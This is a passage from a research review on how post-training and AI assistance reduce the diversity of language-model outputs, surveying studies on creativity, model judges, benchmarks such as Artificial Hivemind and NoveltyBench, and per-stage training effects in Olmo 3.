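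The comparison among the three AI conditions is the strongest evidence here, because students were randomly assigned to them. The comparison with unaided writing is weaker because every student wrote without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second story. Even so, the rise in embedding similarity from 0.647 to 0.710 when students did their own planning is hard to attribute to shared ideas alone, since genre similarity did not rise. Some of the increase may come from ChatGPT's style, which embeddings also detect.

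*One Tool, One Taste?* similarly concludes from earlier research that how much AI narrows a group's work depends on the stage of the creative process at which people use it. The AI's setup may matter too. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found that varying the assistant's persona can reduce convergence. Experiments in which everyone uses the same assistant in its default form may therefore overstate how much variety is lost when people use many different assistants.

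Studies have fairly consistently found the same direction of effect, but its size remains uncertain. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that studies have covered only a few combinations of models, tasks and users. The models studied are also old. Even Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, published in 2026, used ChatGPT 3.5. Users of current systems might get more varied suggestions or rely on them more.

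### Creativity tests given to many models and many people

People working with a model mix their own ideas with its suggestions. Giving people and models the same tests separately avoids this. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and a group of people recruited online tests of alternate uses, the DAT and forward flow, which measures how far successive thoughts move apart in meaning. The models did well individually, but answers varied much less between models than between people.

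The difference remained after Wenger and Kenett controlled for similarities between related models and for differences in how models and people structure their answers. They caution that homogeneity on these tests does not prove homogeneity in all creative work. The comparison also measures variety between models, rather than how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary. Because it compares models with people, it can't show how much of the similarity was already present in base models.

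Essays also show a gap. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found in three studies that each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much to a collection's semantic diversity as a GPT-4 essay did. That ratio probably depends on the size of the collection. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites the same research as showing that the gap widens as more text accumulates. Similar essays may each add something new to a small collection but little to a large one.

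Not every study agrees. "Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans", which had 467 human participants, supplies 52 of the 100 results in Holzner and colleagues' meta-analytic comparison of people with models working alone. The average effect in that comparison, a g of −0.05, suggests that people and models are about equally creative. Holzner and colleagues checked this average by leaving out one result at a time, but that hardly reduces the influence of a study that supplied about half of the results.

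Their average is also fragile because small studies favoured people more often than one would expect by chance, which may mean that some results favouring models went unpublished. A standard correction moved the average to 0.36 in favour of the models. The differences between tasks are probably more informative than the overall comparison.

| Task | Hedges' g (positive = models more creative) | 95% confidence interval |
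|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 1.22 | 0.02 to 2.42 |
| Alternate uses | 0.86 | 0.36 to 1.35 |
| Creative writing | −0.72 | −1.01 to −0.42 |

Models did better than people on short, standard tests but worse on creative writing. This may be because a brick has a limited number of plausible uses, and many people stop after listing a few, whereas a story requires a long series of connected choices. The studies also used different raters and participants, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite *Human vs. LLM Creativity* as further evidence that the gap depends on the task. They also cite research in which models do worse than people on divergent thinking, contrary to the averages in the table.

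The effect of AI assistance can also depend on the task and on which qualities are rated. In the meta-analysis, help from a model improved product ideas (g = 0.74) but had almost no average effect on creative writing (g = 0.05). *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions, while AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value. A single creativity score that combined novelty and usefulness could have hidden that difference.

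These comparisons concern how creative the answers are, and models may score well on a task even when they all give the same answer. Similarly, a better prompt can raise the rating of each idea but leave the group almost as narrow as before. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which differences in originality depended more on the prompt than on the model. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompting strategies, briefs and keywords made individual ideas more novel and unusual, but ideas from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

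### Language models as raters

Human raters are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge creative work. A model can score each text for quality or rate how much two texts overlap. It can compare thousands of pairs, which would be impractical for a panel of readers.

Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to rate both the similarity and the quality of stories from 100 prompts, then multiplied the distance between two stories (1 − similarity) by the quality score of each. By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more diverse stories than SFT or base models did. The result could be sensitive to errors in the quality scores. Suppose two stories by a tuned model each have a quality score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6, while two by a base model each have a quality score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. The tuned pair gets 0.32 and the base pair 0.29. If the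 base model's stories had each been rated 0.65 for quality, that pair would have got 0.34. A slight bias in the ratings toward the polished style of chatbots could therefore change the conclusion.

Shypula and colleagues focused on programs partly because, they say, few studies have tested how reliably language models judge the diversity of model-written text.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shaib and colleagues, which found that language models could not reliably detect "slop", the stock phrasing typical of AI text. A model with this weakness, used as a judge, might also give formulaic stories too much credit for originality. *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* includes "limited differential evaluation" in its title, which suggests that models don't distinguish well between more and less creative answers.

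Models may be more dependable on narrower questions. Hosanagar and Ahn had GPT-4o sort their stories into nine genres, and a model from another developer, Qwen2.5 72B, produced the same broad pattern across conditions. Agreement between two models is a limited check because both could make the same mistakes. Hosanagar and Ahn also used a model to code students' essays about the experience, and compared its results with those of a person who independently coded a fifth of the essays.

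A proper test of a model judge would compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. If a four-person panel has a reliability of 0.63, as in the earlier example, even a judge that gave each story its true average rating would correlate with the panel at only about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore be good against this panel, but it would fall much further short of the maximum against a panel of hundreds. The judge would also need a separate test on sets of texts, because a model could accurately predict readers' opinions of individual stories and still fail to detect that the stories share a plot.

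Human ratings are also imperfect. Typicality bias may lead readers to rate familiar stories higher, and a model trained to imitate their ratings could learn the same preference. For now, model judges are reasonable for simple classification with human spot checks, but there is too little evidence to let them replace people in judging the originality of a story or the variety of a collection.

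## Comparisons of deployed models with each other and with web search

The largest comparisons of deployed models cover dozens of systems and up to 1.7 million answers. They give a fair idea of how much variety users can expect from current products. They are weaker evidence about the effects of tuning because, without the base models, we can't tell which missing variety tuning removed and which the base models never had.

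### Real prompts answered by 25 models

*Artificial Hivemind* takes its prompts from WildChat, a public archive of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers started with 37,426 short English messages to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to pick out those that allow more than one good answer. The resulting collection, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended prompts, 58% of which ask for creative content.

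In the main test, 25 models each answered 100 of these prompts 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers embedded the answers with an OpenAI model and averaged the cosine similarity within each set of 50. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the sets and above 0.9 for about 44%.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but models from one developer probably share much of their training data.

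The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt, took the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model kept to its own style of answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to the count for complete separation (one) than for complete mixing (22). Nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently.

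### How similar different ideas look to an embedding model

*Artificial Hivemind* compares its similarity scores with those of pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that, since they share a topic and usually a format. Using answers from 43 of the models in the original study, they looked for pairs that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They separated the ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer.

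| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (embedding clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

*Artificial Hivemind* reports that 61% of pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 even with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. That is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some real convergence remains. The ratio is rough because the 61% seems to come from a chart that sorts prompts by average similarity, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted individual pairs.

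The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 of the original answers and note what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of them, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The plot used a different selection of models, but weaving probably never formed much of a second cluster. The answers therefore look more concentrated than the original description suggested.

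Time may also be an unusually favourable example. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 topics, the metaphors for time were among the least varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

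The newer models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored no better than the older ones on the original measure. Their answers to the same metaphor prompt had an average similarity of 0.805. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of the criticism. It now describes the clusters as regions of the plot, and the score for unrelated prompts as a guide to the scale rather than a proper baseline.

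### Human ratings of alternative answers

A reward model should give about the same score to equally good answers to a prompt. Otherwise, training will push the language model towards whichever answer the reward model happens to favour. To test this, *Artificial Hivemind* collected 31,250 human labels on answers to 50 prompts. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of 500 pairs. People comparing the same pair often disagreed about which answer was better.

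The researchers then compared the human ratings with scores from six reward models and four language model judges, and with the perplexity of the answers under 56 language models. All three kinds of score correlated less well with human ratings among answers of similar quality and among the answers that people disagreed about most. The researchers conclude that reward models and judges handle equally good alternatives badly.

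Falling correlations are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. A correlation depends on how much the items differ. When answers are almost equal in quality, much of the difference in their average human ratings is due to chance, so even an ideal judge's scores would correlate poorly with those ratings. A more direct test would compare how far apart reward models score answers that people rate the same with how far apart they score answers that people rate differently.

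### Counting answers that are worth reading

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count different answers instead of averaging similarities. Their benchmark has 100 prompts they wrote themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 from WildChat. They treat two answers as equivalent unless a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

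They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. A program then goes through a model's ten answers in order, compares each with one random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if the classifier finds no match. The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, but an appendix gives it as 71%, so small differences between models mean little.

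A second score, utility, combines novelty with quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · nᵢ · uᵢ.

Here k is the number of answers, nᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier answer, and uᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, derived from a reward model. Repetition lowers the score sharply. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10, while one that gave ten different answers of quality 4 would score 4.

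| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

In the Llama and Gemma families, the small models gave more distinct answers than the large ones. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models tested, but its utility was low because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility. The pattern has exceptions, since GPT-4o did slightly better than its smaller version and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion one (2.49).

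Eight members of the research team also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and as a group they were more varied than most of the models. Asked which car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that any one person would probably keep recommending the same car. Whether the model's consistency is a fault depends on whether it should behave like one adviser or like a population.

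### Factual claims in chatbots and search results

Loss of diversity could matter more when people use chatbots to learn about the world. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as free speech, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests on every topic, both with and without extracts from web pages in its prompt.

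A language model split the answers into about 70 million claims. Two claims went in the same group if an NLI classifier labeled each as implying the other. The score for each topic is the Hill–Shannon diversity, the exponential of the entropy of the group shares. It represents the effective number of different claims.

A sample of fixed size misses more rare claims from a varied source than from a repetitive one. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated how completely each sample covered its source from the number of claims that occurred only once or twice. They then discarded claims at random until every model's sample had the same coverage.

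The comparison with web search used the top 40 Google results for each topic, processed in the same way. The search results averaged 3,110 effective claims, 18.7% more than the 2,621 averaged by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true difference is probably larger, because the search samples had lower coverage than the models' samples and this could not be fully corrected.

GPT-5 is also far from typical. In a statistical model of all the results, the average system scored about 940 answering from memory and about 1,600 with web extracts. By that estimate, web search was more than three times as diverse as the average system answering from memory.

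Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in the Qwen family, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 219 points higher and large models about 186 points lower. The scores count false claims as well as true ones, so errors may account for some of the small models' lead. Errors can't easily explain the improvement over time unless newer models also make more false claims.

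The comparison with search sets many authors' work against one model's output. Few people read 40 pages on a topic or send 200 prompts about it, so neither result describes what one person would see. The comparison is better evidence about what a population would learn if everyone moved from search to the same chatbot.

The trend over time also depends on the measure. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding-based method from *Artificial Hivemind* to the same answers, search was still more diverse than the models, but most of the improvement in newer models disappeared, as did the effects of model size and web extracts. They argue that embeddings are too coarse to separate claims. For example, their embedding model gives "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation a similarity of 0.94. The apparent conflict between *Artificial Hivemind*, which found little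 variety, and this study, which found growing variety, may therefore come partly from what each counts as a different answer.

### Names in fiction

Character names avoid much of this difficulty, because a program can count them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five pictures or a list of what they showed. They measured repetition by the collision probability, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. Within one model's stories, it averaged 7.3%, the same as if the model chose evenly among about 14 names. It was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A typical model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters, and models that reasoned before writing did no better.

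Real-world popularity does not explain the favourite names. In French, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of newborns in the national register. In the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the register. Birth records are only a rough guide to the names novelists would choose, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

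Telling each model not to use its 20 most common names cut the collision probability to about 1.6%. Other names then became common, such as Hemlock, which Gemma 3 used 44 times. The models also used more invented names, and the share of characters in the English stories with names found in American records fell from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help.

The most effective method was to ask the model for five sets of names and reject any set containing a name that was already common in its earlier stories. This cut the collision probability to 0.4%, but it requires a running count of names across all the stories, which a chatbot does not have when it answers separate users. The stories themselves changed little. A slightly milder version of the method reduced their average semantic similarity by only 0.013.

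### Shared data as an explanation

Models can become alike in several ways that don't involve the alignment objective. Developers train on much of the same web text. They also train on text from each other's models, which *Artificial Hivemind* names as a possible reason for the overlap between different companies' models. Wright and colleagues found signs of a shared source in models' factual claims. For five of eight countries, the models' answers matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and for none did they match the local-language one significantly more. Asking the questions in English may explain some of this difference.

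Models from different companies may look more alike on Infinity-Chat and NoveltyBench than they would on new prompts. Infinity-Chat's prompts and most of NoveltyBench's come from WildChat, which includes ChatGPT's replies as well as users' messages. A model trained on WildChat may have learned ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts that researchers later used to test it.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that words from a group of 11, including Elias, Elara and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of them. According to IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026), Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories. The IBM article opens by claiming that 88% feature a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne, but that figure is for the whole group of words.

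The 11 words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining data, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that developers of all current models have probably used. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. According to IBM, the two hypothesize that the pattern began with 166 ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, spread to models trained on those conversations, and then to newer datasets that developers built with those models.

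Elias and the river of time probably have different origins. Fortier and colleagues got a base model to produce the river by adding only a friendly greeting, which suggests that the model learned it in pretraining. Elias seems to come from the tuning data. Yet lighthouse stories are rare even among the stories in that data, so their frequency can't explain why they dominate the output, and some part of training must have amplified them. Many of the stories in the data involve copyrighted characters or adult content. Developers may train models to avoid such material, which would leave harmless characters like Elias as the safest choice.

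## Experiments that measure diversity after each training stage

To identify which stage of post-training narrowed a model's output, researchers need to compare copies from before and after each stage on the same prompts, rather than only the base model and the finished chatbot. Kirk and colleagues ran the first thorough experiment of this kind. They trained their own summarisation models, so they knew what data went into each stage.

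### SFT compared with RLHF

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to get the SFT model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. To get the RLHF model, they trained the SFT model against that reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

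The experiment also included a third system, best-of-16, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward score. It uses the same reward model as RLHF but does not change the language model's weights. If best-of-16 lost as much diversity as RLHF, the reward model's scoring would be the likely cause, whereas if it lost none, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause.

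| Comparison | Distinct n-grams (EAD) | Sentence-BERT distance | NLI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt, RLHF against SFT | Much lower | Much lower | No meaningful difference |
| Across prompts, RLHF against SFT | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | No meaningful difference |
| Across prompts, best-of-16 against SFT | Similar or higher | Similar or higher | No meaningful difference |

Repeating the experiment with five sizes of another base model, OPT, gave the same trends in the first two rows. RLHF therefore made answers to the same prompt much more alike, but answers to different prompts only slightly more alike.

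Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the across-prompt loss. One reason for the difference may be that best-of-16 can make any given summary at most 16 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. Yet GPT-4, which judged quality, rated the best-of-16 summaries above the RLHF ones, so on this task, at least, better summaries did not require losing variety across prompts.

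The comparison with best-of-16 covers only across-prompt diversity, but the reward model should affect diversity most within a prompt. If someone asks for a summary of the same post 50 times, the reward model will tend to give the highest score to the same kind of summary each time. Best-of-16 might therefore have lost much of its per-prompt diversity too.

A second experiment varied the KL penalty. Both quality and per-prompt diversity fell as the penalty rose, even though a larger penalty should hold the model closer to the SFT model, which had more diverse outputs. This is hard to explain if RLHF reduces diversity only by moving the model too far from the SFT model.

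For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used models from the AlpacaFarm project, which were also built on LLaMA 7B. They found no meaningful differences in diversity between these models, and reported the summarisation results because those were the most compelling. They suspect the measures work badly on long answers, and note that RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

Another possible reason for the null result is that the AlpacaFarm SFT model learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which had itself been through RLHF. If those answers were already alike, the SFT model's outputs would have had little variety for RLHF to remove. The summarisation model, by contrast, learned from summaries by many Reddit users.

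### Disagreement about which stage does most damage

Later studies attributed the loss of diversity to different stages. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. They found that SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on token-level diversity and on the diversity of whole outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the reward step causes the collapse in diversity on creative tasks.

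Peeperkorn and colleagues tested two open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and OLMo 2, on their Reddit story prompts. Per-prompt diversity declined with each stage of tuning. MAUVE and recall, which compare model stories with human ones, fell much more sharply after DPO than after SFT. RLVR, which only OLMo 2 went through, had little effect.

RLVR may have had little effect because it rewards answers that a program can check, so it doesn't directly train the model to write stories differently. Peeperkorn and colleagues suggest instead that DPO had already removed so much diversity that the model had become hard to change. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations because RLVR always came last.

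There is also strong evidence that SFT reduces diversity. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers. They then measured self-BLEU on story continuations and short instructions, using a scale from 0 to 100 where higher scores mean more repetition between answers to the same prompt.

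| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after SFT | Instructions, before SFT | Instructions, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |

For most models, repetition roughly doubled on stories and more than tripled on instructions. The exception was Qwen3, which was already repetitive before this training and became slightly less so on stories. It kept producing step-by-step reasoning even without an instruction template, which Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute to earlier post-training by its developer. They suspect that Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 had also been through some post-training, so the cleanest results are in the first three rows.

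A language model judge rated the outputs of all six models higher in quality after SFT on both tasks, so some of the lost variety was probably bad text. Pythia's stories, for example, scored 2.9 out of 5 before SFT and 3.7 after.

The experiment shows that SFT can narrow a model's wording without any preference tuning of that model. It included no later training stages, so it can't show how their effects compare with SFT's. Preference tuning may still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the Alpaca answers and these models may have copied a narrowness that RLHF had created in it. The same ambiguity arose with text-davinci-002.

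Other studies add to the disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues cite Dang and colleagues (2025), who found that SFT on reasoning problems raised the accuracy of a single attempt but lowered pass@k, and Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), who found that SFT had little effect on diversity. In a single-author preprint, Liu (2026) grouped repeated answers to each question by meaning. All the answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% after tuning.

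### Three training lines from one base model

Most of these studies followed a single training recipe, so they could not separate the effect of a training method from that of its data. Karouzos and colleagues tried to do so with Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from three lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

The Think line reasons in writing before it answers. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It was then trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three kinds of training, but its SFT data had no reasoning traces and included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero line was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or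 DPO.

The study compared 13 models: the base model, three checkpoints each from Think and Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero with different rewards or lengths of training. Each model answered up to several hundred prompts on each of 15 tasks, 16 times per prompt. All measurements excluded the reasoning traces, so the results concern only the final answers.

The table gives the change in Sentence-BERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance on the same task. PRISM is a set of questions on which people's values differ.

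| Task | Think: SFT / DPO / RLVR | Think keeps | Instruct: SFT / DPO / RLVR | Instruct keeps | RL-Zero keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 / −4 / +4 | 38% | −38 / −23 / −5 | 34% | 93% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | −70 / −8 / +11 | 33% | −20 / −53 / −1 | 26% | 71% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 / −6 / 0 | 30% | −39 / +21 / −37 | 45% | 95% |
| Harder geometry problems | −46 / +3 / +4 | 62% | −9 / −42 / +2 | 51% | 92% |
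| Stories | −56 / −6 / −1 | 37% | −49 / −9 / −4 | 37% | 100% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 / −3 / +1 | 22% | −65 / −11 / −1 | 22% | 95% |

On average, SFT caused nearly all the loss of diversity in the Think line, whereas DPO caused a large share of it in the Instruct line of the same model family. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. They argue that the Think line's answers came from only two teachers and covered a narrow range, which SFT taught the model, so DPO had little diversity left to remove. The broader Instruct data left more for DPO to remove.

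This would explain much of the earlier disagreement. Preference tuning would appear to cause the collapse when the SFT data were broad, as with the Reddit summaries in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, while SFT would appear to cause it when the data came from one already tuned model, as with Alpaca. The stage that causes collapse may therefore differ between training recipes.

The models lost diversity mainly in meaning. On stories, their wording became more varied even as the meanings converged. Most of the increase in lexical diversity came at SFT, which raised the Think line's lexical score from 0.23 to 0.73. The pattern was similar on PRISM, where the Think line's score rose from 0.24 to 0.74, but on school mathematics lexical diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

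These rises in EAD may be consistent with the self-BLEU results, in which SFT made the wording more repetitive. EAD also counts repetition within a single answer, so SFT could raise EAD by making a base model loop less, while still making separate answers share more phrases.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much their low sampling temperature affected the results. The base model's average Sentence-BERT distance was 0.37 at its developers' recommended settings and 0.32 at the low temperature, a small difference compared with the 62% fall at SFT.

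### How much the Olmo 3 comparison can settle

The developers started SFT for the Instruct line from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. The first round of SFT cut diversity to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%. The −38 in the table is the net change from the base model across both rounds, so it doesn't show the increase in the second. DPO then cut diversity to 39% of the base level, and RLVR cut it to 34%.

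One stage of SFT in this family increased diversity. This is some of the better evidence that SFT doesn't inherently reduce diversity, and it fits the idea that the data matter. But it also means the two lines are not independent. An Instruct model trained directly from the base might have kept either more or less than 62%.

Some of the regained variety also came from poor outputs. When GPT-4.1 mini compared the models' news summaries after SFT with reference summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, it chose the Think model's summaries 97% of the time but the Instruct model's only 20% of the time. DPO raised the Instruct model's figure to 95%, while diversity fell by more than half of the base level. On this task, much of the diversity lost during DPO may have come from removing bad summaries.

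On the mathematics problems, however, DPO reduced diversity without improving accuracy. On geometry problems, the Instruct model's diversity fell from 0.179 to 0.096 after DPO, and its accuracy fell from 26.5% to 23.0%. On algebra problems, diversity fell from 0.132 to 0.071 and accuracy from 56.2% to 51.4%.

The Think line had less diversity left for DPO to remove, but this does not fully explain why DPO removed so little. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or more than a third. The same proportion of the Think line's 38 points would have been 14, but DPO removed only four.

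Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in a model that is already narrow, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to its usual output, so there is little difference between them for DPO to amplify. But the two lines also had different preference data. The Instruct pairs included multi-turn conversations and judgements by GPT models, which the Think pairs lacked, and either could have made DPO more damaging.

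The comparison also did not vary the number of teachers on its own, so the advice to draw on more of them is plausible but untested here. The two SFT datasets differed in their sources, their subject matter and whether they contained reasoning. The named sources for the Instruct data are three models from one company, which is not obviously a wider range than two models from two companies.

The two lines also differed much less on open-ended prompts, where people most want variety, than the averages suggest. On stories, PRISM and two sets of general requests, SFT accounted for an average loss of 60% in the Think line and 56% in the Instruct line, and DPO for 5% and 9%. Nearly all the loss on these prompts therefore came from SFT in both lines, perhaps because the second round of SFT failed to undo the loss from the first. The gap between the lines came mostly from summaries, mathematics,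 factual questions and predicting program output.

That result conflicts with Peeperkorn and colleagues, who also used Reddit story prompts but found the steepest drop at DPO. OLMo and OLMo 2 had different SFT data from Olmo 3, which may explain the conflict. The measures also differ. The sharp drop at DPO appeared in MAUVE and recall, which depend on how much of the range of human stories a model covers. Yang and colleagues measured branching factors on story prompts in another open pipeline, and these also fell mainly at SFT.

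Both lines finished with a little over a third of the base model's diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that data determine when a model loses diversity but not how much it loses. Two lines that share a base model and a round of SFT are weak evidence that different data lead to the same final level. All 13 models are also the same size, so the study can't show whether that level would be lower in a larger model.

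### Reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them had changed very little, so this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. The base model solved 56% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 50% to 61% for the RL-Zero models, 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model. On stories, a language model judge preferred RL-Zero's output to the base model's about half the time, as expected if the two were equally good.

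One exception is a version trained for longer on programming. It solved 66.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model, and its average distance between answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. But the average distance between its correct programs was only 0.07, so the variety came mostly from failed attempts.

The type of reward appeared to matter too. The version rewarded for following precise instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the version rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards cause larger losses. The 99% figure depends heavily on one task, predicting a program's output, on which the model's diversity doubled. Without that task, the average would be about 93%. On Alpaca's general requests, both versions lost almost half of the base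 model's diversity.

RLVR after the other stages slightly increased semantic diversity in the Think line but reduced it in the Instruct line. The largest reduction was on school mathematics, at 37% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a model has room to explore when its diversity is already at its lowest, while a model with some diversity left gets pushed towards the most common route to the right answer.

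### Whether the format is to blame

A tuned model receives its prompts in a chat template and may have to reason before it answers. Either the template or the reasoning could reduce the diversity of its output during inference, in which case changing the format would restore some of that diversity without further training.

Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format*, by Yun and colleagues (2025), for the finding that chat templates induce diversity collapse. In story tests by Peeperkorn and colleagues, the template also reduced variety, except in the lexical diversity of Llama 3.1 8B. Quality was lower with the template too, so the lost variety did not bring better stories. Format is still not a separate explanation from training, because a model has to learn what usually follows a template's markers.

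Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer immediately. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task at any stage, except for small increases on stories and precise instructions, and conclude that the collapse is in the weights. Their detailed results are less uniform than this summary suggests.

| Task | Base model | Think, with reasoning | Think, without reasoning |
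|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| HumanEval programs | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |

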